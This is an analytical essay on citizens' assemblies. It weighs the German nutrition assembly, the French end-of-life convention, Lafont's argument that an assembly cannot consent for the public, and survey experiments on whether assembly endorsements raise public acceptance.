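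The next coalition, of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats, promised in its founding agreement to continue the Bundestag's assemblies. In summer 2025 Julia Klöckner, the Bundestag's president, closed the staff unit that organised them. The closure became widely known only that November, according to *‘A terrible signal’* (2025), an article on a German website that campaigns for assemblies. Mehr Demokratie (2025), a pressure group for citizen participation, complained that the Bundestag had also cut the funding.

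According to the civil rights group Humanistische Union, the closure happened because the coalition parties could not agree on a new assembly and because Klöckner wanted to avoid any impression that parliament mattered less. The second reason does not fit the view that assemblies are harmless public relations. If parliament could ignore an assembly without consequence, it would have no reason to worry about its own standing, so Klöckner at least seems to think that *k* is above zero. The simplest way for parliament to avoid those consequences is to hold no more assemblies.

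The new Bundestag did send the nutrition report back to committee. In November 2025 the opposition Left Party proposed a motion calling on the government to act on every recommendation and report on progress by mid-2027 (Latendorf, Pantisano and colleagues, 2025, *Die Handlungsempfehlungen des Bürgerrates „Ernährung im Wandel“*). But *‘I googled it first’* (2026), an interview with two assembly members on the same campaign website, records that two years after the handover the federal authorities had implemented none of the nine recommendations. One of the two, Karen Bömelburg, found the failure to adopt the energy-drink limit especially hard to understand, since it would cost nothing. The Spanish evidence suggests a cheap proposal should have had a good chance, but low cost evidently doesn't help much when no majority in parliament wants the measure.

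Party politics explains much of this. The coalition that commissioned the assembly lost power, and the Christian Democrats had not voted for it. An assembly that takes most of a year and then needs legislation can easily outlast the government that commissioned it. The Left has since moved for another assembly, on equal living conditions across the country. *Einberufung eines Bürgerrates zu gleichwertigen Lebensverhältnissen* (Hausding, 2026) gives 8 October 2026 as the date for the debate.

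Lower levels of German government have been more receptive. In *Bürgerräte 2025*, Wieczorek (2025) counts seven processes at state level and 41 in municipalities that year. He singles out Baden-Württemberg, whose parliament passed a school reform in January 2025 that restored the nine-year path to university entrance. A forum chosen by lottery had discussed the change and made detailed recommendations. Parents had also been petitioning for it, so the reform can't be credited to the forum alone.

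### The French convention on the end of life

The best evidence against the sceptics comes from France. Its government weakened or dropped most of the proposals from a citizens' convention on climate. It later convened another on the end of life, and asked the members whether the existing rules suited the situations dying people face. The 184 members met from December 2022 to April 2023, and about three quarters of those who voted favoured some form of assisted dying, under conditions.

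The government introduced a bill in April 2024, but it lapsed two months later when President Macron dissolved the National Assembly. Olivier Falorni, a member of the new Assembly, introduced another in March 2025. Senioractu's *Aide à mourir* reports that the Senate rejected this bill in January, May and July 2026, the last time by 169 votes to 164, and that a joint committee of the two houses failed to find a compromise. The government then used its constitutional power to give the National Assembly the final say.

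Deputies passed the assisted-dying law on 15 July 2026 by 291 votes to 241, with 29 abstentions (Vidal, *La proposition de loi sur l'aide à mourir définitivement adoptée*, 2026). It applies to adults with a serious, incurable and life-threatening illness at an advanced or terminal stage who also meet conditions on residence, suffering and capacity to decide. On 14 August the Constitutional Council, which reviews laws before they take effect, upheld the whole law with some reservations (RTL, *Une forme d'assistance au suicide sous conditions*, 2026). The ruling removed the last constitutional obstacle to promulgation, the formal step that brings a law into being.

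A government that wanted only credit and delay would have had many chances to let this bill die, and the dissolution alone would have been a sufficient excuse. But the case is less decisive than it looks, because the government might have pursued the reform without the convention. Atlasinfo's *Fin de vie* traces the reform both to the convention and to a promise Macron made in his 2022 election campaign. Polls had shown large majorities for assisted dying for years. In the notation above, *v* was probably positive before the members met.

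The convention may have had more influence on the content. The largest group of members wanted patients to be free to choose between taking the lethal substance themselves and having someone else give it to them. Under the law, patients must take it themselves unless they are physically unable to, in which case a doctor or nurse may give it. A smaller group of members had preferred roughly that arrangement. The convention's position was therefore fully adopted if judged by its general principle, but only partly adopted if judged by the most popular version of it.

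Assisted dying also differs from policies like the minister's waste store, which specialists want and residents don't. Most of the public wanted assisted dying, and much of the resistance came from doctors. The convention did not win over the committed opponents either. Several hundred of them gathered near the National Assembly for the final vote, and the pressure group Alliance Vita said it would ask the executive to delay applying the law.

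### Slow influence and the agenda

Supporters of assemblies reply that counting adopted recommendations misses most of what assemblies do. The chair of the German food committee said the nutrition assembly had made politicians and the public think about food and farming again, whatever happened to its nine proposals. Font and his co-authors also acknowledge that participation may affect policy by changing the agenda, an effect their study did not measure.

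This is plausible but hard to check. A test would compare the time parliament spent on food before and after the assembly, and then compare that change with the change for similar subjects that had no assembly. The chair offers no such comparison, and he was speaking for the body that had just failed to adopt anything. Hearings, at least, can be counted. Five of the nine German recommendations got a hearing at which assembly members were invited to speak, a result that a lobby group with a good idea would welcome.

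Another reply to the incentive argument is that members aren't always so powerless. After the German assembly closed, Bömelburg took on keeping its members in touch, and some of them still meet online every month to press their recommendations. Biggy Kewitsch, the other member in the interview, says that individuals have started discussions in their own towns, where decisions are often more direct. These efforts make members slightly harder to ignore. Both women want future commissioning authorities to say in advance how they will deal with the results, and Humanistische Union would go further and oblige parliaments to consider them.

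The argument that assemblies influence policy slowly needs a deadline, because without one no failure could count against it. The French convention on assisted dying suggests a rough deadline of 39 months, about the time between its final report and the last vote on the law. Two years after the report, neither house had passed a bill, so anyone assessing the convention then would have recorded a failure. The German nutrition assembly will reach the 39-month point in May 2027. However, the French government had put a bill before parliament within about a year of the report, and no German government has yet done so for free school lunches.

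## The case that an assembly cannot consent for everyone else

The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that giving an assembly the power to decide makes a political system less democratic. Her objection would remain even if governments carried out every recommendation in full, which would answer most of the other sceptics' complaints.

Suppose the region around the site for the waste store has 500,000 of the country's 10 million people, and so five of an assembly's 100 members. After months of study, the assembly backs the site by 85 votes to 15, with four of the five regional members against. The minister announces that the citizens have given their consent, although most people in the region still oppose the store.

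### Lafont's premises

Lafont's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Laws coerce people. A democracy owes everyone it coerces reasons that they could accept, so that they can regard the law as their own.
2. An assembly is worth holding because study changes its members' minds. If it didn't, an opinion poll would do.
3. Once their minds have changed, the members no longer think what the public thinks.
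4. The members also disagree with each other, as the public would, so the winning side can't stand for everyone.
5. People outside therefore have no particular reason to expect that the majority reached the conclusion they would have reached themselves.
6. Asking them to accept the verdict anyway is asking for blind deference, and people who defer blindly are not governing themselves.

Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory*, presents the core of this objection as a dilemma. Advocates describe an assembly as a mirror, because it resembles the population, and as a filter, because study turns raw opinion into considered judgement. If the filter entitles an assembly to decide, it is hard to see why its members should be ordinary citizens. Specialists might filter better, and so might a panel that excluded anyone likely to be biased, as juries do. It would also be odd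 to let the unfiltered public go on electing governments. If the mirror entitles the assembly to decide, filtering undermines that entitlement because it makes the members unlike everyone else. Presenting their new opinion as the people's voice would then be "usurpation".

Deliberation can change participants' opinions substantially. Lafont, in *Sticking to the Long Road of Participatory Democracy*, cites a deliberative poll in Japan where support for privatising the pension system fell from 69% to 35%. Advocates can reply that the second figure shows what the whole country would think if it had studied the matter. Charles Girard, in Verfassungsblog's *Lessons from the French Citizens’ Climate Convention* (2021), doubts that this claim has a definite meaning, because two assemblies working under similar conditions may reach different results and an entire citizenry could not deliberate the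 way 150 people do.

The dilemma is less strict than it looks, though, because people's opinions can change while their interests and values stay the same. A farmer who learns some geology still has a farmer's interests. Pénigaud de Mourgues, in *The Oasis and the Mirage. Lottocracy as a Test for Democratic Theory*, points out that elected parliaments also claim both to reflect the diversity of views and to pick out the best ones, apparently without contradiction. But his observations of two French conventions rather support Lafont, because the members evidently changed in more ways than by learning facts. They formed strong emotional bonds and disliked any procedure that set them against one another. They started out humble about being ordinary people, but soon claimed a right to influence because of their competence.

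### When deference is blind

MacKenzie and Warren would answer that selective trust isn't blind, because a citizen who relies on a panel has judged whom to trust.

In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, Lafont (2020) replies by defining more precisely the blind deference that worries her. A person defers blindly when they have no reason to expect the decision to match the one they would have made themselves with the relevant information, as when a voter picks a candidate by tossing a coin. A voter who knows little about the subject isn't deferring blindly if they have grounds to expect a match. But deference can be blind even when there is a good reason for choosing whom to defer to. Someone may defer to a panel because it is competent and honest, and still have no idea whether it shares their priorities.

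MacKenzie and Warren's argument requires an assembly's members to share the interests of the people who rely on them. Lafont says this can't hold for everyone unless the vote is unanimous. She adds that people outside the assembly have no more reason to think the majority shares their values than to think the minority does.

That last claim goes too far. If the assembly resembles the country, someone who has no idea where she stands is more likely to belong with the 85 than with the 15. Lafont comes close to conceding this. She discusses a voter, invented by the political philosopher Robert Goodin, who defers to majorities because of a proof that, under certain conditions, majority rule gives her what she wants more often than any other rule. Lafont agrees that this voter isn't deferring blindly. The same reasoning seems to cover a voter who relies on a large majority of a representative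 assembly. In *Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference*, Goodin (2020) argues that there are many reasonable ways to take account of other people's judgement between those two extremes.

Of the 95 members from outside the region, 84 (88%) voted for the site. A voter on the far side of the country who has never thought about nuclear waste could reasonably follow them. Only one of the five members from the region voted for it. Five people are too few to estimate anything, but suppose that 20% of the whole region would also accept the site after the same months of study. A resident who defers to the assembly then has a four in five chance of getting a decision she would have rejected. She also has good reason to suspect this, because she knows she lives in the affected region.

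So selective trust is defensible against Lafont's objection for people with no special stake, but not for those whose consent the minister most needs. The volunteers' skew towards people who trust the government would weaken the case for it even among people with no special stake. Residents could read the evidence and see whether the majority convinces them. Lafont replies that they would then be trusting themselves and not the assembly, which is true but is no objection to using the assembly only to inform people.

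### Whether bypassing the public works

Lafont also predicts that deciding in this way "won't be democratic and it won't work". She thinks people will do their part only if they can see a decision as at least reasonable. This is plausible for vaccination, which needs millions of people to cooperate. A waste store needs much less from the public, mainly that people don't block the road. People also pay taxes under codes they have never read, and Lafont offers no measurements to support her prediction.

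Her best example concerns crime. The philosopher Philip Pettit suggested letting a commission that represents both experts and the public control sentencing, so that politicians couldn't exploit the anger that follows a horrific murder. Lafont replies that no amount of such anger would bring back the death penalty in Europe, because an overwhelming majority of Europeans have made up their minds against it. Informing a hundred people and bypassing the rest leaves a policy open to manipulation and backlash. In the case of the store, a leak at a similar site abroad would give an opposition party the chance to turn voters against it.

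The history of the death penalty fits her argument less well. When France abolished it in 1981, polls showed that most people wanted to keep it, and opinion turned against it only later. Public endorsement can therefore follow a decision. But elected politicians made that decision, and François Mitterrand had declared his opposition to the death penalty before he won the presidency that year, so voters knew whom to blame.

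### Members whom nobody can dismiss

In *The Lottocratic Mentality* (2024), Lafont and the political theorist Nadia Urbinati attack the broader idea of lottocracy, or government by people chosen by lot. In a long review of the book, Pénigaud de Mourgues picks out three confusions that Lafont and Urbinati find in lottocracy.

Supporters of lottocracy mistake an equal chance of ruling for an equal say. In a country of 10 million, each person has a one in 100,000 chance of getting one of 100 seats, and those selected "exercise unilateral power over others". In an election, by contrast, everyone helps to choose between rival programmes, and the winners have to work within that choice. Supporters also assume that a small copy of the people can stand in for the people, which Lafont and Urbinati compare to the populist's claim to embody them. And they treat politics as a set of problems to solve,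 when much of it consists of conflicts between people who want different things.

Pénigaud de Mourgues thinks the comparison with populism is unfair, since nobody says "You must obey me, because I am like you". Lafont and Urbinati also mainly criticise something much more ambitious than an advisory assembly, which they don't expect anyone to introduce soon. But their point about conflict applies to the store, because the region and the rest of the country disagree about who should live next to the waste, and better information may not change that.

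A simpler, parliamentary version of the objection is that an assembly member, unlike an MP, can't be voted out for backing the store. Lafont and Urbinati ask how members could answer to the wider public while exercising their right, as citizens, to make up their own minds. Many members don't seem to think they should answer to it. When researchers asked members of the French climate convention whom they represented, the great majority of respondents said themselves or people like them.

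Girard answers that representative systems already accept sources of legitimacy other than election, as they do for courts and independent agencies. An assembly could earn some legitimacy through its diversity and its distance from party politics. Lafont allows that an assembly might legitimately share power with a body such as a court. Elections also protect a small region less than the objection implies, since one with 5% of the voters can vote out its own MPs but hardly the government. Those MPs do at least have a motive to fight the store to the end, while the five assembly members have only their own opinions to motivate them.

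Pénigaud de Mourgues goes further and imagines a referendum in which voters approve some form of rule by lot, with free debate, a recognised opposition and the power to reverse the decision. He sees no ground for calling the result undemocratic. Lafont answers arguments of this type by saying that people who authorise a dictator don't live in a democracy merely because they can revoke the authorisation. Her comparison shows that authorisation alone doesn't make a system democratic, but it is a poor guide to a body that decides one question and then dissolves.

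The accountability objection is strongest against using an assembly as political cover. If a minister can say that the citizens chose the site, residents have nobody to vote against, because the assembly's members aren't on any ballot and the minister denies that the choice was hers. An assembly can blur responsibility in this way even when it has no formal power.

### Whoever sets the question

An authority that has already chosen a policy can shape an assembly's answer without lying. The wording of the question may be enough, even with balanced speakers. In this invented example, 100 members have three options.

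| Members | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | Bury the waste at the site | Keep it in surface stores | Search for another site |
| 33 | Keep it in surface stores | Search for another site | Bury the waste at the site |
| 32 | Search for another site | Bury the waste at the site | Keep it in surface stores |

If the minister asks whether to bury the waste at the site or leave it on the surface, burial wins by 67 to 33, but the site loses by 65 to 35 if she asks whether to use it or search for another. The results differ even though nobody has changed their mind or heard a biased speaker. Even with all three options on the table, she can get the site approved by controlling the order of the votes. She first puts surface stores against a new search, which surface stores win by 68 to 32, and then puts burial against surface stores. Burial wins that vote by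 67 to 33, so she can truthfully report a two-thirds majority.

Preferences don't often line up this neatly, and members who notice the trick can demand another vote, but they may not notice it. Pénigaud de Mourgues found that French members were very compliant towards the organisers and alarmingly unaware of the organisers' influence, and that facilitators were the real "masterminds" of the discussions and worked more or less unchecked. Giraudet and colleagues agree that the steering bodies strongly framed the climate convention's work, but conclude that members kept their freedom of choice and could, for example, take the carbon tax off the agenda.

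Lafont holds that setting the agenda is itself a political act and needs democratic control. Parliaments have agenda-setters too, but they also have an opposition with the motive and standing to complain about a loaded question. An assembly could have a similar check if opponents of the site helped write the question and chose half the speakers, and if members could add options. A criminal trial can be fair even though the prosecutor wants a conviction, because the defence has equal standing.

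An assembly convened to legitimize a policy already chosen is therefore suspect from the start, but organisers can remove much of the suspicion. The minister could help by promising in advance to drop the site if the assembly rejects it. But that promise would also give her more reason to steer the assembly towards approval, so an assembly with more power over the decision needs stronger safeguards against interference.

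### Adding a vote

The most direct answer to Lafont is to let everyone else decide. Giraudet and colleagues note that Landemore and the Finnish political scientist Maija Setälä, among others, suggest pairing assemblies with referendums, perhaps over several rounds. Girard likes the combination because a small group works out a proposal and the electorate accepts or rejects it, so neither has to stand in for the other. He adds that an assembly that claims to be the people makes a referendum look redundant. That claim can also make an assembly reluctant to face one, and members of the French climate convention declined to put most of their proposals to voters, who they feared would reject them.

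Lafont mostly accepts this. She and Urbinati favour a scheme in which citizens initiate and ratify ballot measures, and a mini-public selects and amends them in between. She worries about voters who follow the assembly without looking at its reasons. She imagines a measure that would have won 65% of the vote but gets 80% because of these voters, which makes its opponents look far more isolated than they are. The measure passes either way in that example. It would be more troubling if such voters raised its support from 45% to 60%. But voters have always taken cues from parties and newspapers, and a referendum campaign at least gives opponents a chance to contest the assembly's cue. There is also the opposite risk that voters may never hear of the assembly.

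Pairing the assembly with an elected parliament gives voters back someone they can punish. Equality by Lot's *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024), a blog post by a supporter of sortition, argues that deference to a chamber chosen by lot needn't be blind if its bills must also pass an elected house, where the public can scrutinise them. The public would then know what the chamber was doing, but this wouldn't give residents any reason to expect the outcome to match their own views. Deferring without such a reason is the kind of blindness Lafont objects to.

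None of these arrangements settles whose vote should count. In a national referendum, everyone in the region could vote no and still make up only 5% of the ballots. In a regional referendum, a few hundred thousand people could veto a store that the whole country needs, and any other region could do the same. The choice of electorate decides the result, and an assembly can't make that choice neutral.

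### Advice and consent

Suppose the minister treats the 85 to 15 vote as advice. She publishes the arguments on both sides, including those of the four regional members who voted no, defends the site at public meetings in the region and puts it to parliament under her own name. The objection about blind deference no longer applies, because nobody has to defer to anyone. The accountability objection doesn't apply either, provided she doesn't later shift responsibility to the members. Steering remains a problem, because slanted advice misleads parliament and the public even when it doesn't bind them.

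Lafont favours assemblies for some purposes of this kind. Campaigners could cite an assembly that disagrees with public opinion to make people reconsider their views, or one that agrees with the public to challenge a government that ignores both. An assembly could also alert people to decisions they haven't noticed, such as those on gene editing or trade treaties. If most of the country opposes the store, the 85 votes are a good reason for the country to reconsider. But Lafont's argument fits poorly if only the region opposes it, because she has in mind minorities who use an assembly to challenge a settled majority, and here the majority would be using one to press a minority.

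If the minister treats the vote as the region's consent, better procedure could still answer the steering objection, but the other objections apply in full. Even a unanimous vote wouldn't help much, because the five members from the region would have agreed only for themselves, not for the other 499,995 people who live there. Discussing what experts may decide in a pandemic, Lafont writes that "Citizens must take their own risks in light of their own values and preferences." By the same reasoning, the 95 members from other parts of the country can't accept the risk for the region's residents, even if they have learned a lot of geology.

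The country may still be entitled to build the store. Democracies put prisons and motorways where the neighbours don't want them. A parliament that does so has overruled the neighbours, but they can still go to court and campaign for a reversal. Lafont values courts because they give even the losers a reasoned judgment, which they can use to reopen the argument. A minister who reports that the region has consented suggests that the argument is settled. Residents may eventually consent in the weak sense, by letting the lorries pass, but the assembly can't do that on their behalf.

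## Whether an assembly's endorsement changes what the wider public accepts

An assembly can't consent on behalf of the people who live near the waste store, but news of its verdict might make some of them more willing to consent. Political scientists test this with survey experiments. Each respondent reads a short text about a political decision, and chance determines whether that text mentions an assembly. With enough respondents, a clear difference between the groups' answers is probably due to the assembly rather than to chance differences between the people in each group.

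The answers can measure three things that are easy to mix up: whether respondents think the process was fair, whether they support the policy, and whether they would accept a decision they dislike. Fairness ratings measure perceived legitimacy. Acceptance is the closest a survey gets to public consent, although ticking "willing" is much easier than letting lorries pass your house for thirty years. Support matters because, if the assembly's endorsement persuades people that the store is a good idea, the minister needs consent from fewer people who dislike the decision.

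### Irish respondents who always lost

Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022) report the most useful experiment on acceptance in *Scaling Up?*. In December 2020 and January 2021, they asked 1,309 Irish citizens about a tax-funded plan to pay every adult €200 a week, and a smaller sum for each child, in place of most other welfare benefits. Taxes would rise to fund it. Respondents first said whether they agreed with the plan, and later read that the decision had gone against their view. Including only losers makes sense for a study of consent, because winners tend to accept a decision however it is made.

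A third of the respondents read that no assembly had taken part. Another third read that an assembly had recommended the outcome they disliked and that the final decision followed its advice. The rest read that an assembly had recommended the outcome they preferred and that the final decision went against its advice. In each group, half read that parliament made the decision and half that voters made it in a referendum. All respondents then rated the fairness of the process and their willingness to accept the result on scales from 0 to 10.

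When the final decision followed the assembly's advice, the fairness rating was 0.96 points higher than with no assembly, and acceptance was 0.58 points higher. When the decision went against the advice, fairness still rose by 0.45 points, but acceptance rose by only 0.14, too little to distinguish from zero. Letting voters decide instead of parliament raised fairness by 1.49 points and acceptance by 1.17. A referendum therefore raised acceptance about twice as much as an assembly whose advice was followed. This fits Lafont's view, since a referendum asks the losers themselves rather than a sample of people in their place.

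An assembly might still increase public acceptance of a decision made by referendum. When parliament decided, estimated average acceptance was 5.5 without an assembly and 6.3 with one whose recommendation it followed. When voters decided, the corresponding estimates were 6.8 and 7.1, a smaller gain that could be due to chance.

If answers follow a bell curve and anyone above 5 on the willingness scale counts as accepting the decision, the 0.58-point difference means roughly that 59% of the losers accept a decision by parliament without an assembly, and 67% accept it with an assembly whose advice prevails.

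Almost all the gain came from people who rated their trust in politicians at 5 or less out of 10. People with more trust gave similar answers whether or not there was an assembly. This is what the trusted-proxy theory predicts, and it counts against Ballangé's argument that mini-publics depend on the confidence people already have in the system. People with strong views on basic income moved about as much as people with weak ones, which is encouraging for contested policies. But Germann and colleagues warn that comparisons between smaller groups are less reliable.

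According to a footnote, 71% of respondents in the experiment favoured basic income, compared with 55% in an earlier national survey. Every respondent read about a decision that went against their preference, so about seven in ten read that the country had rejected a policy they wanted, and only three in ten read that the government would impose one they opposed. The residents near the waste store are in the second position. A second Irish experiment on the same policy, in late 2022, had almost equal numbers of supporters and opponents, and the supporters responded significantly more to an assembly. An average over both groups may therefore overstate an assembly's effect on people who face an unwanted policy.

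### Ignored advice in Flanders

The Irish results suggest that a government loses nothing by convening an assembly and ignoring it, at least the first time. Van Dijk and Lefevere reached the opposite conclusion in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium (*Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, 2022).

The study's 3,102 respondents came from a university's volunteer panel and were older, more male and better educated than the population. In June and July 2020 they read invented newspaper articles about how the Flemish government would spend an extra €10 million on transport. In some versions, 50 randomly selected citizens heard experts, deliberated and recommended two measures from a list of eight. The government then adopted both, one or neither. In the comparison version, the government discussed the matter internally and decided.

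The two experiments used different scales, so the table gives each effect as a percentage of its scale's full range. The assembly rows compare a decision that involved an assembly with one that did not. The referendum row compares a decision by voters with one by parliament.

| Experiment | What respondents read | Fairness | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | Decision follows the assembly | +9.6 | +5.8 |
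| Ireland | Decision goes against the assembly | +4.5 | +1.4 (may be chance) |
| Ireland | Voters decide, not parliament | +14.9 | +11.7 |
| Flanders | Government adopts both measures | +10.7 | +7.5 |
| Flanders | Government adopts neither | −10.7 | −8.8 |

The experiments' results are fairly consistent when a government follows an assembly's advice, but they differ when it ignores the advice. In Flanders, ignoring the assembly also reduced trust in the government. Adopting one of two measures seemed to do some harm as well, though Van Dijk and Lefevere treat that result as exploratory. The results were much the same when the comparison article described a broad consultation with experts and interest groups.

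Van Dijk and Lefevere suggest that an ignored assembly is worse than none because convening one amounts to a promise to listen, and people resent a broken promise more than the absence of one. They cite a laboratory game by the political scientists Hibbing and Theiss-Morse, in which one player divided $20, always keeping $17 and giving the other $3. Recipients who could say something beforehand thought the divider less fair, and were less satisfied with their $3, than recipients who had no chance to speak.

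Differences in the wording of the texts could also explain the different results. All the Irish respondents, including those in the group without an assembly, first read that the question could go to an assembly. People in that group may therefore have felt that the authorities had passed up a chance to consult them, which would lower their ratings and make an ignored assembly look better by comparison. The Flemish comparison article didn't mention assemblies. The ignored assembly in Ireland had also sided with the respondent, so people who read about it at least learned that a group of informed citizens agreed with them. Nobody has tested these explanations, and which experiment better predicts a real case probably depends on whether the public expected an assembly.

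In a Flemish study, adopting the assembly's advice raised acceptance on average, but among respondents who got the measures they liked least, the gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Few respondents were in that group, so the estimate is imprecise. They had wanted a different transport project, and had not faced a loss as serious as a fall in the value of their homes.

### Whether it matters who the members are

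Under the trusted-proxy theory, people will follow an assembly if its members seem like them. According to Van Dijk and Lefevere, Pow and co-authors found in 2020 that people who see the members as "people like me" are more supportive of mini-publics and more willing to accept the outcomes. It is unclear which causes which, because people who already like the idea of an assembly may be quicker to see its members as similar to themselves.

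The second Irish experiment directly varied the assembly's membership. Its 1,308 respondents read that parliament had decided against their position on basic income. In most versions, an assembly had first recommended that decision. If the assembly closely mirrored the population, ratings of fairness and acceptance both rose by 17% of the scale, well above the gains in the first experiment. If it had five percentage points too many graduates, the gains fell to 9% for fairness and about 5% for acceptance. If it had five points too many members who had initially disagreed with the respondent, the gains fell by roughly half. With 20 points too many, the gains disappeared.

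An assembly can easily be skewed that much, since the people who volunteer differ from those who don't and most organisers set no quota for opinions. Respondents also minded having too many graduates, even if they had degrees themselves. They apparently wanted the assembly to resemble the country, not just to include many people like themselves.

In practice, however, people rarely hear such figures about an assembly, and they may react less when they do. While Luxembourg's national climate assembly was meeting in 2022, researchers told survey respondents facts about its members, for instance that 40% had a master's degree, compared with 30% of the population. On the whole, this hardly changed respondents' willingness to accept the assembly's recommendations, but those who had been sceptical of the assembly became more willing after learning that it fairly represented groups they belonged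 to.

Composition may have mattered so much more in Ireland because the Irish respondents knew only what the text told them, whereas the Luxembourg respondents could already have an opinion of a real assembly. However, a ten-point surplus of graduates is also milder than the worst Irish version. Sipma and Jacobs describe a similar experiment in *Representativeness of Deliberative Mini-Publics and Perceived Legitimacy*, on the Dutch climate assembly, whose organisers did select members partly by their opinions on climate change. The experiment compares people told about the members' backgrounds and opinions with people told nothing extra.

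### Support for the policy itself

An endorsement could also work by changing people's minds about the policy. Boulianne (2017), in *Mini‐publics and public opinion*, ran two telephone surveys of 400 people each, in 2013 and 2014, and told some respondents about a mini-public. Hearing about it changed support for some policies but not others. In both surveys, people who heard about the mini-public had a stronger sense that they could understand and influence politics. The mixed result on policies is hard to interpret because the samples were small. If half of the 400 heard about the mini-public, the survey could reliably detect only differences of about 14 percentage points or more, so hearing about it may well have had a modest effect on support for the policies where none was visible.

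Climate taxes are a harder case because they cost people money. In *Changing Attitudes on Climate Change*, Gastil, Már and Pfeffer gave people in Germany and the United States the same message in favour of such a tax, attributed to the government, an environmental group or a mini-public. They measured support for the tax, willingness to pay it and beliefs about the consequences of climate change. When attributed to the mini-public, the message had a significant effect in five of six tests, with a small to moderate impact on average. When attributed to the government or the environmental group, it had a significant effect in only two of twelve.

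The experiment suggests that the messenger matters, since the message stayed the same. The results are promising for anyone who wants to use an assembly to build support for a carbon tax, but counting significant results is a crude way to compare messengers, because two nearly equal effects can fall on opposite sides of the statistical threshold. The three measures in each country also came from the same survey, so they are not really separate tests. And people who say in a survey that they would pay may change their minds once they have to.

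It is less clear that trust explains why the messenger matters. Már and Gastil found that a citizens' panel could change American voters' choices and improve their knowledge largely regardless of whether the voters trusted it. (People of colour trusted the panels more than white people, and poor people more than rich people.) The weak link between trust and influence fits poorly with the trusted-proxy theory, in which voters follow the members only after judging them trustworthy. Perhaps the panels gave people good arguments. Lafont would prefer that explanation, because a voter who is convinced by the arguments isn't deferring to anyone.

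### What happens when someone argues back

The main weakness of this research is that most respondents read a short, usually hypothetical text with no campaign against it. The first Irish scenario mentioned that the media had widely debated basic income, but it didn't present the debate. In practice, if a minister announced that 85 of 100 citizens had backed the waste store, the residents' association would quickly respond that the members came from elsewhere and were unusually trusting of the government, and that the ministry had chosen the geologists. Some of these claims could be true, and the second Irish experiment suggests that one true fact about who sat in the assembly can remove half the gain.

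Respondents also answer within minutes of reading the text, and the effects could fade soon afterwards. In the first Irish experiment, 22% couldn't correctly say afterwards whether an assembly had taken part. Among those who had read about one, 34% couldn't recall its recommendation. The main results were similar among the roughly 40% who remembered everything, but people have much more time to forget outside a survey.

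Studies using such texts have produced findings on referendums and other procedures that broadly match those from field experiments and real decisions. Germann and colleagues still want to see their results repeated with real assemblies. Kevins and Robison included some of the missing conflict in two British experiments on climate assemblies, varying which party had set up the assembly and whether the parties had fought over creating it. However, a dispute over whether to hold an assembly is milder than a campaign against its recommendations.

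### Two Canadian provinces vote

British Columbia and Ontario have held referendums on assemblies' proposals, with opponents free to campaign. After British Columbia's electoral reform won 57.7% of the vote in 2005, just short of the 60% required, Ontario copied the procedure. Its assembly had a chair and 103 members chosen by lottery, one from each electoral district. In 2007 they voted 94 to 8 to recommend a mixed system, in which voters choose both a local representative and a party. The referendum that October had the same threshold, and 36.9% of voters supported the change.

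Both assemblies were close to unanimous, and both ballot papers stated that the proposal came from a citizens' assembly, yet the referendum results were 21 points apart. Near-unanimity among the members evidently can't get a proposal passed if it faces enough other difficulties. Ontario's plan would have added 22 seats to the legislature and filled 39 seats from party lists, which is hard to sell to people who dislike politicians. Much of the press also opposed it.

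The wording of the question may also have mattered. In 2005, British Columbians answered yes or no to the assembly's system. Ontarians chose between the existing system, which the ballot named first, and the alternative. British Columbia's second ballot, in 2009, also used that form, and the 39% support for the alternative was close to Ontario's result. This makes it risky to credit the assembly with the high vote of 2005, although two similar results don't prove that the wording was responsible.

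The surveys in British Columbia couldn't separate the effect of knowing about the assembly from the enthusiasm of people who already wanted reform. An experiment can, because researchers choose at random who hears about the assembly. But an experiment can't reproduce a campaign, and the referendums can't show how people would have voted without an assembly. Together, the two kinds of evidence suggest that the effect is real but easily outweighed by other influences.

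The two votes also measured support rather than consent. Both proposals failed, so voters who rejected the new system didn't have to live under it. The losers were the people who wanted reform, even though they were a majority in British Columbia.

### How many people hear of it

An experiment tells everyone in the relevant group about the assembly. A government can't do that, so the effect on the whole population is smaller:

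population effect = share aware × effect on those aware

The table applies this to the 0.58-point gain in acceptance from the first Irish experiment. The last column uses the same rough conversion as before.

| Share aware of the assembly | Gain in acceptance (0–10 scale) | Extra losers who accept, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.58 | 8 |
| Two thirds (Ireland's 2016–18 assembly) | 0.39 | 6 |
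| 40% (Oregon's panels in 2010) | 0.23 | 3 |
| 10% (invented) | 0.06 | 1 |

Ireland is close to the best case for public awareness, since its assembly dealt with abortion and received wide coverage. Even there, Germann and colleagues report that only about half of voters could identify basic features such as random selection. If only one person in ten in a country has heard of the assembly, its effect on acceptance would barely show in a national poll.

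Even a small overall effect can matter when a vote is close. British Columbia's electoral reform fell 2.3 percentage points short of the required threshold in 2005. If knowing about the assembly raised the yes vote by 12 points among those who knew (a hypothetical figure), telling another fifth of voters about it would have added 2.4 points, just enough for the reform to pass.

Multiplying the average effect by overall awareness can also overstate the gain, because the people who would respond most may be the least likely to hear of the assembly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the population distrusts politicians, and that hearing of an assembly raises acceptance by one point among them and not at all among everyone else. The average effect is 0.5 points. If 40% of the distrustful half and 80% of the others have heard of the assembly, overall awareness is 60%, and multiplying the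 two gives a gain of 0.30 points. The true gain is 0.20 points, because only a fifth of the population is both distrustful and aware of the assembly.

For the waste store, awareness in the region matters more than national awareness. Nearly everyone there would know about an assembly that had recommended burying waste in their region. They would also know about the compensation, the lawsuits and the four regional members who voted no, so the assembly's endorsement would probably have a smaller effect on them than in any of these experiments.

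### The chance of being honoured

If an ignored assembly does harm, convening one is a gamble. Let *g* be the legitimacy a government gains by following the advice, *l* the legitimacy it loses by not following it, and *p* the chance that it follows. The expected change, compared with never convening an assembly, is *pg* − (1 − *p*)*l*. This is zero when

*p* = *l* / (*g* + *l*)

In Flanders, following the assembly's advice raised acceptance by 0.45 points on a seven-point scale, and ignoring it lowered acceptance by 0.53. An assembly would therefore raise acceptance on average only if the chance that the government follows its advice is above 54% (0.53 / 0.98). The threshold is 50% for fairness, where the gain and the loss were both 0.64 points, and 57% for trust in the government to take good decisions about transport, where the gain was 0.20 and the loss 0.26. By these figures, a government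 that is less likely than not to follow the advice should not convene an assembly.

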